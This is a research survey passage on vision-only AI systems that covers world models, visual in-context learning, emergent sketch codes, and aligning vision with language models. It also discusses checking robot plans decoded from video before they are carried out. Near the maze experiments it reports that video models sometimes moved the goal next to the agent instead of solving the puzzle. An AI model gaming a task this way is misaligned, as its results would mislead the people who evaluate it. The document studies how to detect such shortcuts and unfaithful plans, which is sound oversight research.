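Newer systems can generate a video of what might happen next and use it to answer a question. In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) call this concrete reasoning, and distinguish it from abstract reasoning, which uses words to reason about goals and rules. They connected a language model that accepts images to a video model and tested the combined system on multiple-choice questions about puzzles and real scenes. When requesting a video was optional, the language model often didn't request one, even when it would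 have helped. When it got a video for every question, it sometimes did worse because it relied on videos that looked plausible but were wrong.

The researchers then trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to decide when to request a video and whether to trust it. During training, an evaluator with access to the real outcome scored these decisions.

| Version | Puzzles | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
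| Before training | 33.2% | 39.8% |
| Trained only to imitate example decisions | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Full training | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Full method, but with a video for every question | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Full method, but without checking the videos | 65.3% | 64.8% |

The fully trained model requested a video for only 42.5% of the questions. It accepted 92.3% of the useful videos and 9.0% of the badly corrupted ones. A system that imagines futures also has to recognise when it has imagined the wrong one. A language model did this here, so a vision-only system would need another way to do it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a visual network could learn to do the checking.

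### Abstractions without symbols

Negation is hard to show in a picture because a photograph of an empty table shows the absence of a cat and the absence of a teapot equally well. People single out one absence with an agreed sign, such as a red line through a cigarette. A vision-only system could still represent some absences. If it expects a cup behind a screen and the cup isn't there, its prediction error is specific to the cup. But it would have difficulty telling anyone about the missing object.

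Recognizing exact quantity depends more on learning than on what an image can show. Photographs of 1,000 sheep and 1,001 sheep differ if every sheep is visible, but the system would have to learn a procedure for finding the number. The homesigners lacked such a procedure.

Laws and dates depend on agreements between people. A bicycle's appearance doesn't show who legally owns it. Someone with months of street footage might keep track of the week by noticing that shops close every seventh day, but the footage wouldn't show that people call the year 2026. A system that only sees can learn such facts only from signs people have made, such as a receipt or a calendar.

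Some mathematics works well in pictures. Three dots placed in an L-shape around a single dot make a square, and adding L-shapes of five and then seven dots makes larger squares. This shows that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². But a drawing has only so many dots, so to accept it as a proof you have to see that the next L-shape will always make a larger square. It is much harder to show in a drawing that there is no largest prime number. Algebra is also written in visible marks, so a vision-only system could learn it or invent something similar. It would probably need some kind of symbols, though not speech.

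The Wus similarly think that words or programs suit facts about which parts an object has and how they connect, while learned numbers are better for the exact shape of a leaf. They also point out that much of what we can see has never been described, such as how a particular stroller folds.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers object that intelligence comes from acting in the world and that a system can't get it by taking in images. In the white paper, Yilun Du argues that pushing, lifting and opening objects teaches a robot things it would struggle to learn by watching. The robot can also compare what happened with what it predicted and correct itself. Du cites the kittens that saw the world from a basket as evidence that vision develops properly only when an animal controls its own movements.

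In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that a general system must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. He concludes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for such tasks, since you can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. He also doubts that developers can build a general system by joining separately trained modules for text, images and actions, because each module may represent the same concept differently. He thinks interaction with the environment should come first.

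Du's objection is a good one against systems that only watch, but a vision-only system can also act. If it flicks the tins and watches them slide, it is doing what Du recommends. Spiegel's proposal is also closer to a visual system than his title suggests, since he would use a single perception system for images, video and text. He says that a model with a human-level understanding of the visual world shouldn't make a serious distinction between images and text.

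Another reply is that a system can learn more from watching than the objection implies. The network that Aw and colleagues trained never moved anything, yet it learned to predict what a moving hand would do to an object. However, the children wearing the cameras chose where to go and what to pick up, so the network benefited from their actions.

Kataoka and co-authors expect a good generative model to become an internal simulator, in which a system could try out actions before taking them. This could replace some practice, but simulation can't show which of two real tins is heavier. A simulator with the wrong friction will also keep giving wrong results until someone compares it with the world.

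A system that controls a body may also need senses other than sight. Ramanan notes that most demonstrations of walking robots, including some that do backflips, use no vision and rely on sensing the positions of the robots' own joints. These demonstrations show how useful bodily sensing is for movement, but not that a general system must have it. Its absence matters more if the chosen standard of generality includes skilled manual work.

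The table sorts the main limits by where they come from.

| Source of the limit | Limit | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Weight, heat or sound that leaves no visible trace | An action with a visible result, or a sensor that draws its readings |
| Modality | Ownership, dates and other facts that depend on agreement | Written records in the images |
| Modality | Intentions that don't affect behaviour | Asking, though people may lie |
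| Current training | Poor judgement of friction in real videos | More varied real footage |
| Current training | The high cost of learning abstractions from pixels | Better training methods, more computation or additional senses |
| Current training | Trust in imagined futures that are wrong | Training to check them against real outcomes |
| Current training | No experience of the results of its own actions | Letting the system act while it learns |
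| Interface | No way to tell the system what the task is | Solved examples or pictures of the goal |
| Interface | A correct solution that the system can't draw | A simpler form of answer, such as choosing a picture |
| Interface | No way to say that something is absent | An agreed visual sign |

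## Giving tasks to a system without words and getting answers back

A vision-only system can be good at solving problems and still be of little use if nobody can tell it which problem to solve or understand its answer. A method that works well for setting tasks may work badly for getting answers back, and vice versa. A photograph of a tidy kitchen shows a robot what its owner wants, but the robot can't use it to explain why it has stopped. Some methods need no language, while others add a language model, which makes communication much easier but makes it harder to know which part of the system worked out the answer.

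### Showing solved examples

In visual in-context learning, a user gives a trained network a solved example as a pair of pictures, and the network applies the same change to a new picture without any retraining. *What Makes Good Examples for Visual In-Context Learning?* (2023) credits an early version to Bar and colleagues, whose 2022 network had learned to fill in missing patches of figures from academic papers. *Instruct Me More!* (2023) uses the same kind of four-cell canvas:

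1. The user picks an example, such as a photograph of a dog and a copy in which the dog is white and everything else is black.
2. Software puts the two pictures side by side in the top row of the canvas.
3. A new photograph, perhaps of a cat, goes in the bottom left cell. The bottom right cell stays empty.
4. The network fills the empty cell. If it has picked up the task, it draws a white cat on black.

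The example also shows what each colour means, like the legend of a map. In *Conquering the Retina* (2025), which applies the method to eye scans, the example pairs determine which colour stands for which kind of tissue.

A single example usually fits several rules. Suppose the "before" picture has a red circle on the left and a blue square on the right, and the "after" picture has only the square. The user may have meant "remove the red object", "remove the circle" or "remove the object on the left". Ten more pairs with a red circle on the left wouldn't help. But one pair with a blue circle on the left and a red square on the right, in which the square disappears, rules out "remove the circle" and "remove the object on the left". More examples can improve results, as *What Makes Good Examples* found, but the user has to guess which misreadings are likely. The system might still infer "remove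 anything in a warm colour", and nobody would notice the mistake until a picture included, say, an orange object.

Current systems often fail even when the example is clear. In *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave six models one example pair for each of 106 combinations of task and dataset. None could reliably rotate a picture by 90 degrees after being shown a rotated one. One model, Painter, brightened dark medical scans instead of removing noise from them, because it had learned to brighten dark photographs in training. Halady and colleagues conclude that most of the models use the example to select a task they already know.

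They found two main exceptions. SD-VICL, which ranked first overall, has a built-in mechanism for matching parts of the new picture to parts of the example. The other was Bar and colleagues' network, which may have learned such matching because the academic figures it trained on had no fixed layout. Neither is free of language, since SD-VICL is built on an image generator that learned from captions, and those figures are full of writing.

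Scoring is difficult too. In one colouring task, the example showed a wolf in a snowy forest and the new picture was a grey bison in a forest. The Large Vision Model's colours were closer to the original photograph, but Halady and colleagues argue that SD-VICL's suited the example better. *Show Me Examples* (2026) reports that even the largest proprietary models failed its test of inferring an idea from a set of pictures.

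### Marks, goal pictures and drawn answers

Pointing is often quicker than giving examples. A user can draw a box around an object, or an arrow to show where it should go. But a red box might mean "remove this" or "look at this", so the system has to learn the convention first. When Halady and colleagues marked objects for removal with red boxes, SD-VICL consistently erased the boxes and their contents but damaged the rest of the scene, and the other models mostly failed.

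Changing the picture can also help a system that takes text. Veo 3's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) found that changing the input image often improved reasoning more than rewording the instruction. Finding a good image still took a fair amount of trial and error.

A goal image shows the result the user wants, such as a laid table. The system compares it with the current scene and acts to reduce the difference. This needs no vocabulary, and anyone can see whether it has worked. But a photograph also shows details such as the afternoon light and a chip in one plate, and the system can't tell that these don't matter. Several photographs of tables laid in different rooms would help by showing which details can vary.

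A goal image also doesn't show how the goal should be reached. The instructions "wash your hands before you lay the table" and "lay the table" produce the same final image, as do "don't touch the vase" and "put the vase back afterwards".

The system can answer by drawing, for example by tracing a route on a map, putting a dot on each joint of a body, or colouring a scene by distance. People can check these drawings at a glance, and a program can often score them. But the user and the system need the same legend. Several of the models that Halady and colleagues tested drew depth in the colours they had learned in training, not those in the example, so a reader who relied on the example would have misread near and far. Drawings work well for showing where something is or what shape it has, but much less well for giving a reason or expressing uncertainty, unless the user and the system have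 agreed on signs for these.

### Codes that two agents work out together

Such signs don't have to come from people. The philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 how two parties could arrive at them without a prior language. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both get a reward if the action suits the state. The signals mean nothing at first, but if a signal happens to lead to a reward, both have a reason to use it the same way next time.

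Researchers mostly use a version called a referential game, in which the sender knows which of several objects is the target and the receiver has to pick it out. Suppose there are eight equally likely objects and the sender can make one of four marks. The receiver can connect each mark with only one best guess, so at least four objects never get chosen. With N objects and M possible messages, the highest possible success rate is

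**P(correct) = M / N, if M is no larger than N**

which here is 4/8, or 50%. More training can't raise it. If the sender makes two marks in order, there are 4 × 4 = 16 messages, enough for all eight objects with eight to spare.

The agents could assign those messages arbitrarily, or they could use the first mark for one of four shapes and the second for one of two colours. The second kind of code is compositional: each part of a message has its own meaning, so the sender can describe a blue star even if the agents have only discussed red stars and blue circles. *Contrastive Multimodal Learning for Emergence of Graphical Sensory-Motor Communication* (2022) has agents draw signals with a simulated arm, and tests whether the signals are compositional and whether different agents use the same sign for the same thing.

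*Learning to Draw* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) replaced the fixed marks with sketches. One network draws strokes to identify a photograph, and a second network uses the drawing to pick out the photograph. Training traces the second network's mistakes back through the drawing program to the positions of the strokes, so both networks learn together. The networks succeeded with real photographs, and changing the aim of the game made their drawings more like pictures or more like abstract symbols.

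In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021), Qiu and colleagues studied that change over several rounds of drawing. They measured how far the sketches still resembled their objects and how far they had become conventional signs. The receiver could do little more than indicate whether it needed more drawing. *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering* (2023) made the exchange more interactive and scored the drawings on accuracy, complexity and whether people could interpret them.

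That last score matters because two agents that train only with each other can develop a private code. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) tests sketches on agents from other groups that never trained with the sender, and finds that training in larger populations makes the sketches easier for these strangers to understand. This is the most encouraging recent result for communication without language, but the strangers are still networks, and people may not understand the same sketches. The games also mostly involve identifying things, and agents rewarded only for that have no reason to develop a sign for "if" or "not yet".

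### Translating into a language model

People already use language to communicate ideas that no picture shows, and an adapter can connect a vision system to a language model. The adapter is a small network that converts the vision system's representations into a form the language model can use. Developers usually train it on captioned pictures and leave the two large networks unchanged. Users can then ask questions and get answers in ordinary language, including about such ideas.

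The adapter can be very simple. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) connected image networks trained without captions to a language model using little more than a rotation that aligns the two sets of representations. They fitted it on 30,000 captioned photographs. When describing photographs from another collection, COCO, the system scored 0.838 on CIDEr, which compares a caption with those that people wrote. Earlier captioning systems that relied on 400 million image–caption pairs scored between 0.345 and 0.918.

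A more flexible adapter did worse on new pictures. In a comparison that used a slightly different version of the system, the rotation scored 0.802 on COCO and a small two-layer network scored 0.585. The rotation can't distort the representations to fit peculiarities of its training photographs.

Pictures can even be linked to words without matched pairs. A vision network represents cats as closer to dogs than to aeroplanes, and a language model does the same with the words. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used such patterns to match categories of pictures to their names. They tried 33 vision models and 27 language models, and many combinations did much better than chance. But they worked with small sets of categories, because the number of possible matches grows very fast, reaching 3,628,800 with only ten categories.

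Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extended the idea to individual photographs and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, works roughly as follows:

1. It sorts the photographs into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30.
2. It matches the two sets of clusters so that the distances between them agree as well as possible.
3. It uses this to make provisional pairs of individual photographs and captions.
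4. It finds the rotation that best lines up the pairs, makes new pairs, and repeats this a hundred times.

*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) made the search more reliable by pooling several vision networks and several language models before matching. All the vision networks process the same photographs, so the researchers know which representations belong together without captions. Matching networks one pair at a time failed in 68 of 105 runs, while the pooled method, ConsensusAlign, never failed.

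The table shows how often a wrong caption ranked above the right one on COCO. Random matching would give 50%.

| Method | Pairs used to match images and text | Wrong captions ranked above the right one |
|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP, average of 21 combinations | None | 15.4% |
| ConsensusAlign, average of 21 combinations | None | 1.0% |
| Balestriero and LeCun's text network, one combination | None | 1.8% |
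| CLIP, trained on images and text together | 400 million | 0.06% |

In a collection of 40,000 captions, even 1% means that 400 wrong captions rank ahead of the right one. ConsensusAlign named the contents of photographs correctly only 19.6% of the time, averaged over ten collections, though that was up from 10.9% with separate matching. A captioning system that Balestriero and LeCun fitted without any pairs scored 0.158 on a set of Flickr photographs, compared with 0.430 for one fitted with 30,000 pairs.

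"Without pairs" also needs qualifying. Balestriero and LeCun trained their text network to give similar representations to different captions of the same image, and most of those captions came from a model that uses CLIP to process images. The matching step used no image-text pairs, but CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of them, so paired data had already influenced the text.

### How far the two kinds of representation agree

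All of this depends on vision and language networks representing the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different modalities converge on the same representation of reality as they get larger (the Platonic representation hypothesis).

A common test compares how vision networks and language models represent captioned photographs. It finds the ten photographs that a vision network represents most similarly to a given one, does the same for its caption with a language model, and counts how many items the two lists share. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found an overlap of 13.5% when there were 1,024 items to choose from, but 0.8% when there were 15 million. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections.

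In a small collection, both networks may match a car to the same item because it is the only other car. When there are millions of items, the vision network picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues also let the lists of closest matches grow with the collection, which tested only broad similarity, and the overlap stayed stable. Longer captions made the two networks' representations more similar, but stopped improving the match at 100 to 250 words.

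Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on some similarity measures even if their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly finds that the trend weakens when distances have to agree more exactly.

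Balestriero and LeCun defend convergence with a theorem. If two networks learn from the same relations between scenes, and certain other conditions hold, their representations will be identical except for a rotation. One condition is that every picture and every caption fully determines its scene, but a caption like "a man on a bench" fits many scenes. In practice, their text network shared 18.4% of its neighbours with a vision network in the 1,024-item test, compared with 15.4% for a language model more than 600 times larger. How a network is trained therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the agreement is still low.

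Part of the dispute is about what counts as agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis is about a very strong kind of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, a weak kind. For translation, coarse agreement is enough to report that there is a car in the street, but probably not which way its front wheels are turned. A user who wants that detail will probably need some matched examples. A few may help a lot, since GeoWarP with 20 pairs did at least as well as five of seven competing methods with 1,000.

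### Reading and writing text as pictures

A vision-only system could also learn language from pictures of text, as PIXEL did. The user would write a question on an image, and the system would draw its reply in letters. Written questions and replies can express negation, dates and conditions, and the system needs no adapter, but it first has to learn a language from pixels.

Current image and video generators can draw legible words but rely on text components to decide what to write. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tested such models by having them write answers on a canvas. They answered correctly only when a text component had produced the answer first. With a prompt rewriter, which often put the answer into the prompt, the image model Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 86.0% and the video model MiniMax-H3 scored 98.3%, so spelling was not the main obstacle.

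The researchers also examined what Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder passed to its image generator without a rewriter. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the start of the correct answer was among the ten most likely continuations, but the generator wrote none of these answers.

### Checking where the answer came from

When a method adds a language model, the answer may come from that model instead of the visual system. In *Thinking with Video* (2025), the video model Wan 2.5 had to work out how many children are in a park with six girls and twice as many boys. It wrote 18, but its prompt rewriter, a language model, had already solved the problem and described the solution for it to draw. With the rewriter switched off, accuracy on this kind of problem fell to nearly zero.

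Some developers divide the work this way on purpose. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) introduces a rewriter that does the reasoning so that the video model only draws the result. This makes sense if the aim is a good video, but the video is then not evidence of visual reasoning.

Questions about pictures have the same weakness, because their wording often gives away the answer. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 49% to 60% of 960 questions correctly without the image, and 57% to 94% with it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice task without images, although scores fell by up to 60 points on tasks that needed them. Models may also give no sign that an image is missing. When *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked models which of four things was visible in an image but supplied no image, several answered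 "a person's arm".

The basic control is to keep the question the same and change what the language model receives from the visual system.

| What the language model receives | If the answer comes from the visual system | If the language model supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct representation | Correct | Often correct |
| A blank representation | No better than guessing | Same as before |
| The representation of another picture | Describes the other picture | Same as before |

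Balestriero and LeCun ran a similar test on an earlier version of their captioning system. It scored 0.668 on COCO with the fitted rotation and 0.038 with a random one. If the language model had merely been writing plausible captions, the rotation would have made little difference.

The questions should concern facts that are hard to guess. A tester could put three stickers in a scene and choose each one's colour at random from four. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, so a language model that can't see the picture would name the right one less than 2% of the time. Objects with surprising properties are also useful, but the question mustn't hint at the surprise. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) rejects questions that contain words like "unusual", since these point the model towards an odd answer.

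Passing these tests shows that the answer depends on the picture, but not that the visual system did the reasoning. An adapter could pass along the layout of a maze and leave the language model to solve it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a related problem among language models. When one described another's internal state, it sometimes reported only what it could have worked out from the original input.

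A tester can check for this by giving the language model the maze directly, without the visual system's representation of it. If the language model does just as well, its translation adds no evidence that the visual system found the route. A better test is to have the visual system draw its route first, then ask the language model to describe the drawing. Some of the routes should be wrong, because a language model that is solving the maze itself will tend to correct a wrong turn instead of reporting it.

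## Reading a visual system's plan before it acts

A route that a system draws can also serve as a plan for people to check before the system follows it. That would be especially useful with robots, whose mistakes can be expensive or dangerous. A generated video can show more, such as which objects a robot will pick up and where it will put them. How much a viewer can rely on the video depends on how the system uses it.

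### Generating the plan as a video

The simplest design uses one network to imagine the result and another to work out how to move, as the robotics tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes. Someone could use it to check plans as follows:

1. A video model receives the current camera image and a goal, and generates a short video of the robot reaching the goal.
2. A person or a program looks for anything unacceptable in the video.
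3. An inverse dynamics model, which infers what movement leads from one frame to another, turns the video into commands for the robot.
4. The robot carries out the commands, and the viewer compares the camera's recording with the video.

The video model can learn from ordinary footage, so only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings that include a robot's commands. The goal can also be specified without words. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), the video model receives the desired motion of an object and generates video of a robot producing that motion.

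Comparing the planned video with the camera footage pixel by pixel would cause false alarms whenever the light changed, so it makes more sense to compare the positions of objects. Suppose the video ends with a mug on a rack, but the camera shows the mug lying on the table. The video may have shown an impossible grip, the inverse dynamics model may have inferred the wrong actions from a good one, or someone may have bumped the table. A long run of matches is some evidence that the plans are reliable, but even 100 in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

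The system in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) predicts the next chunk of video, then infers the actions that lead to it. Planning in short pieces lets the robot notice mistakes sooner. But anyone viewing the prediction sees only the next few moments, so a bad plan may look harmless in each chunk.

Developers also have to trade speed against the ability to revise a plan. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that denoises a whole video together with a streaming model, which finishes each part before starting the next and can't go back to correct a wrong turn. After the same training, the whole-video model solved 90% of the paper's mazes and the streaming model solved 12%, but the whole-video model took about 38 seconds for each step of output and the streaming model took 0.7 seconds. The paper's own method,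 HDR, makes a rough draft of the whole video before streaming the details. It solved 78% of the mazes and was as fast as the streaming model.

Qian and colleagues also used HDR to plan for a real robot arm, which carried a plush toy through a maze of toy blocks. More varied manipulation is still very hard. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, the best of the nine listed systems succeeded 3.8% of the time.

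### Decoding a half-finished video

A viewer doesn't have to wait for the finished video. At any denoising step, a program can calculate the estimated clean video, which is the model's current guess at the final result:

**x̂₀ = xₜ − t × v(xₜ, t)**

- xₜ is the noisy state, the block of numbers that the model is denoising.
- t is the noise level, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean video.
- v is the velocity that the network predicts, meaning the direction and rate of change from the clean video towards the noise.

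The formula follows from how developers train these models. They mix a clean video with noise, so that xₜ = (1 − t) × clean + t × noise, and train the network to predict the velocity, noise − clean. Subtracting t times the velocity from xₜ cancels the noise and leaves the clean video. Suppose one number in the clean video is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.75. The noisy number is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The formula gives −0.1 − 0.75 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the clean value.

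Early in the process, many different videos could still emerge. The network is trained to predict roughly their average, so its early estimates look blurred. If two routes are about equally likely, both may be faintly visible.

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, used this formula to read routes from Wan2.2 and a similar model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, which also takes a picture and a written instruction. In most of the mazes, an elf has to reach a gift without entering any of the frozen lakes. The procedure is:

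1. Run a few denoising steps from a random seed.
2. Calculate the estimated clean video and decode it into ordinary frames.
3. Find the elf in each frame by looking for the largest patch that differs from the starting picture, and record which grid cell it is in.
4. Score the route, and finish only the videos with the best scores.

The score is

**c = 1 − d(end, goal) / d(start, goal) − 0.5 × λ**

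where d is the distance in grid steps, ignoring obstacles, and λ is the share of frames in which the elf is on a lake. Suppose the elf starts six steps from the gift. A legal route that reaches it scores 1, and a legal route that stops one step short scores about 0.83. A shortcut that reaches the gift but spends a fifth of the video on a lake scores 0.9. The shortcut therefore loses to a complete legal route but beats an incomplete one.

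### How early the route appears

To compare an early route with the final one, Newman and colleagues mapped where movement occurred in each. For each grid cell, they counted the pixels that differed from the background over the whole video. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if the movement is spread over the cells in the same proportions and 0 if no cell has movement in both.

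On 163 4×4 mazes, Wan2.2's maps had an average similarity of 93% by step 5 of 40 and were almost identical by step 10. This doesn't mean that 93% of the routes were final by step 5. The measure also ignores the order of events, so an elf walking the same route backwards would produce the same map. Still, the agreement is much higher than chance, since routes from different seeds differed by 68%. When the researchers added noise back to a partly finished video and denoised it again, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25%. The seed therefore seems to determine much of the route before the network starts denoising.

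This reduces the computation needed to try many seeds. With 400 denoising steps, a user can finish ten videos of 40 steps each. Alternatively, the user can finish one video and reject 72 others after five steps each, for a total of 73 candidates. Decoding the 73 early estimates also takes time, so the actual speedup is smaller than the reduction in steps. For the same accuracy, screening was 1.1 to 3.2 times as fast as finishing every video.

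The program that scored the routes was good at predicting which videos would succeed. Newman and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful video scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Maze size | Success with random choice | Success with the two best-scoring seeds | Success with the best possible choice | AUC |
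|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.7% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 0.901 |
| 6 × 6 | 14.9% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 0.855 |
| 8 × 8 | 3.9% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 0.953 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.8% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 0.939 |

On the largest mazes, the checker still ranked the candidates well, but they rarely included a good one. The main problem was path length. Wan2.2 was reliable on paths of up to nine steps, even in large mazes, but its success rate dropped sharply at around 12 steps, and it solved fewer than 10% of mazes that needed 13 or more. The number of lakes made almost no difference. Newman and colleagues suggest that a five-second video is too short for the elf to finish a long path.

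The researchers therefore chained several videos together, using the last frame of the best partial solution as the first frame of the next video. On paths of 10 to 13 steps, accuracy was 7% when they finished every candidate video, 16% with early screening, and 67% with both screening and chaining. Most of the improvement came from chaining, which could also use up to three times as much computation.

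Checking early plans can also catch cases where the model changes the maze instead of solving it. When the path was too long, the model sometimes moved the gift next to the elf or added a second elf near the gift. In a set of small mazes where a lake forced a long detour, 80% of the failures involved the gift moving. The checker can catch this because it knows the gift's original position. If it accepted the new position, it would count these failures as successes.

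### Reasoning across denoising steps

A whole-video diffusion model works on every frame at each denoising step, so the end of a maze route can influence the beginning. Wiedemer and colleagues instead compared Veo 3's frames to a language model's written reasoning, with each frame building on the one before. That comparison is natural for a maze video, because the elf takes one step after another.

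Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that reasoning happens mainly across denoising steps. Their main model was the puzzle-trained Wan2.2 from the VGI-Bench tests. They decoded its estimates during denoising, and in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected, they saw several candidate solutions or a blend of them. A robot appeared to take both the upper and the lower route through a maze, and a plant moved towards four different shelves. In a pattern puzzle, large and small circles overlapped where the next circle should go. In later steps, all but one of the candidates faded.

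The averaging in the estimated clean video may explain some of this. If the network is unsure between two routes, the formula should produce a faint picture of both, whether or not the network is comparing them. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates make sense for the task, unlike ordinary blur, and that they are more common in the puzzle-trained model than in general video models. This shows that the model has narrowed the possibilities to sensible ones, but not how it chooses between them.

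The researchers also replaced frames with random noise during denoising. The model's score on a set of visual puzzles fell from 0.685 to below 0.3 when they replaced every frame at one step, but fell far less when they replaced one frame at every step.

The result is hard to explain if the model reasons strictly frame by frame, because a ruined frame should then spoil every later one. A whole-video model can repair that frame from its neighbours. But the two disturbances aren't equally severe, because wiping every frame at one step destroys all the progress so far. The experiment therefore shows that the model carries essential information from step to step, but it doesn't rule out some reasoning that follows the order of the frames.

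The number of frames still matters. Versions that produced 1, 5 and 17 output frames scored 0.581, 0.619 and 0.663, respectively. Wang and colleagues think the model uses the frames as a scratchpad, where it can store intermediate states while it works on the whole solution. Their conclusion applies only to models that denoise the frames together. A streaming model finalizes its frames in order, which may be why Qian and colleagues' streaming model did so badly on mazes.

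### Does the model correct its mistakes?

Wang and colleagues give examples of apparent self-correction. In one, the model first drew a rotated shape with the wrong number of cubes, then corrected both the number and the arrangement. They also found that the model was most sensitive to noise around steps 20 to 30, which they interpret as the period when it settles on a conclusion. Newman and colleagues found that the route was usually clear by step 5.

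He et al. looked for self-correction in four openly available models, using the realistic tasks in VGI-Bench. They decoded the models' estimates at several steps and labelled how the visible solution changed.

| Change in the visible solution | Steps 3 to 4 | Steps 4 to 10 | Steps 10 to 20 | Steps 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too unclear to judge | 22.2% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No change | 70.1% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 90.6% |
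| Correct to wrong | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong to correct | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong to a different wrong solution | 6.8% | 23.1% | 24.8% | 9.4% |

All the percentages fit a sample of 117 videos, so 0.9% is probably a single video. Solutions changed fairly often up to step 20, but almost never from wrong to right. The models had little chance to correct themselves, because they rarely solve these tasks. A fairer test of self-correction would use tasks that a model solves about half the time.

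The three studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. A faint alternative hardly affects Newman and colleagues' similarity score. Suppose the final route covers seven cells with equal movement, and an early estimate shows the same route plus three extra cells at 40% strength. The similarity is

**7 / (√7 × √(7 + 3 × 0.4²)) ≈ 0.97**

An observer would see two candidate routes, although the maps agree by 97%.

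The peak in sensitivity at steps 20 to 30 is also compatible with an early decision. If the model has chosen its route by step 5, wiping every frame at step 25 still destroys that choice and leaves fewer steps to make another. Wang and colleagues also found evidence of early decisions. At the first denoising step, they replaced the network's representation in one middle layer with one from a scene with different objects, and this often changed which object the model selected.

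The tasks probably matter too. A small maze has only a few sensible routes, and the rest of the picture stays the same. On larger mazes, Newman and colleagues got better results by checking at step 10 or 15. A model probably settles the rough layout early and details such as the number of cubes later. Zhu and colleagues' success in training only the first half of the denoising steps fits this explanation. To test it properly, researchers would have to apply all three measurements to the same model, seeds and tasks.

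A plan that looks acceptable at step 5 should get another check before the robot moves. An early estimate can rule out many bad candidates, but the models in VGI-Bench were still swapping one wrong solution for another between steps 10 and 20.

### When the shown plan doesn't drive the action

In the two-network design, the inverse dynamics model works from the generated video, so changing the video should change the action. Many newer robot models, called world-action models, connect prediction and action more loosely. The part that chooses actions may also receive recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. Its actions could then depend very little on the generated video, and a viewer could learn little from the video about what the robot will do.

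*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's actions depend on the future it imagines. The test disturbs the imagined future inside a single model and measures how its actions and success rate change. Mixing the future with noise shows whether its content matters, and swapping its two parts shows whether their order matters. Comparing a model that can read its imagined future with one that can't isn't enough, because the two were trained separately.

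A more direct test of a displayed plan would be to replace it with a different one. If the imagined video shows the robot reaching for a blue cup but the arm still goes to the red one, the video isn't controlling the choice of cup. One test may not be enough. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) found that a robot model's dependence on its imagined future changed during the task, and that different stages depended on nearer or more distant moments in that future.

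Developers also have a reason to skip the readable video, since generating it takes time. *Long-WAM* (2026) runs four denoising steps on the predicted future, stops while it is still mostly noise and passes the network's internal numbers to the part that chooses actions, without ever turning the future into pictures. *iWAM* (2026) argues that a robot model may not need to generate a future if its internal features already contain enough information about what is likely to happen. A viewer could still decode Long-WAM's unfinished future with the clean-video formula, but would probably get a very blurred picture. This method can't be used on a model that generates no future.

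### Goals, reasons and harder scenes

Even a video that controls the action leaves out the reason for it, just as footage of a man taking a bicycle doesn't show whether he owns it. A video also shows only one possible future, so a plan that shows a robot carrying a knife across an empty kitchen can't also show that the robot would stop if a child came in.

A viewer can learn more by changing the starting picture. Adding a child to the kitchen and generating a new plan would test that rule. If the new plan still shows the robot swinging the knife past the child, the viewer has found a problem without asking the system for a reason. But this works only for situations that someone thinks to try, and a good response in one picture doesn't guarantee the same response in another.

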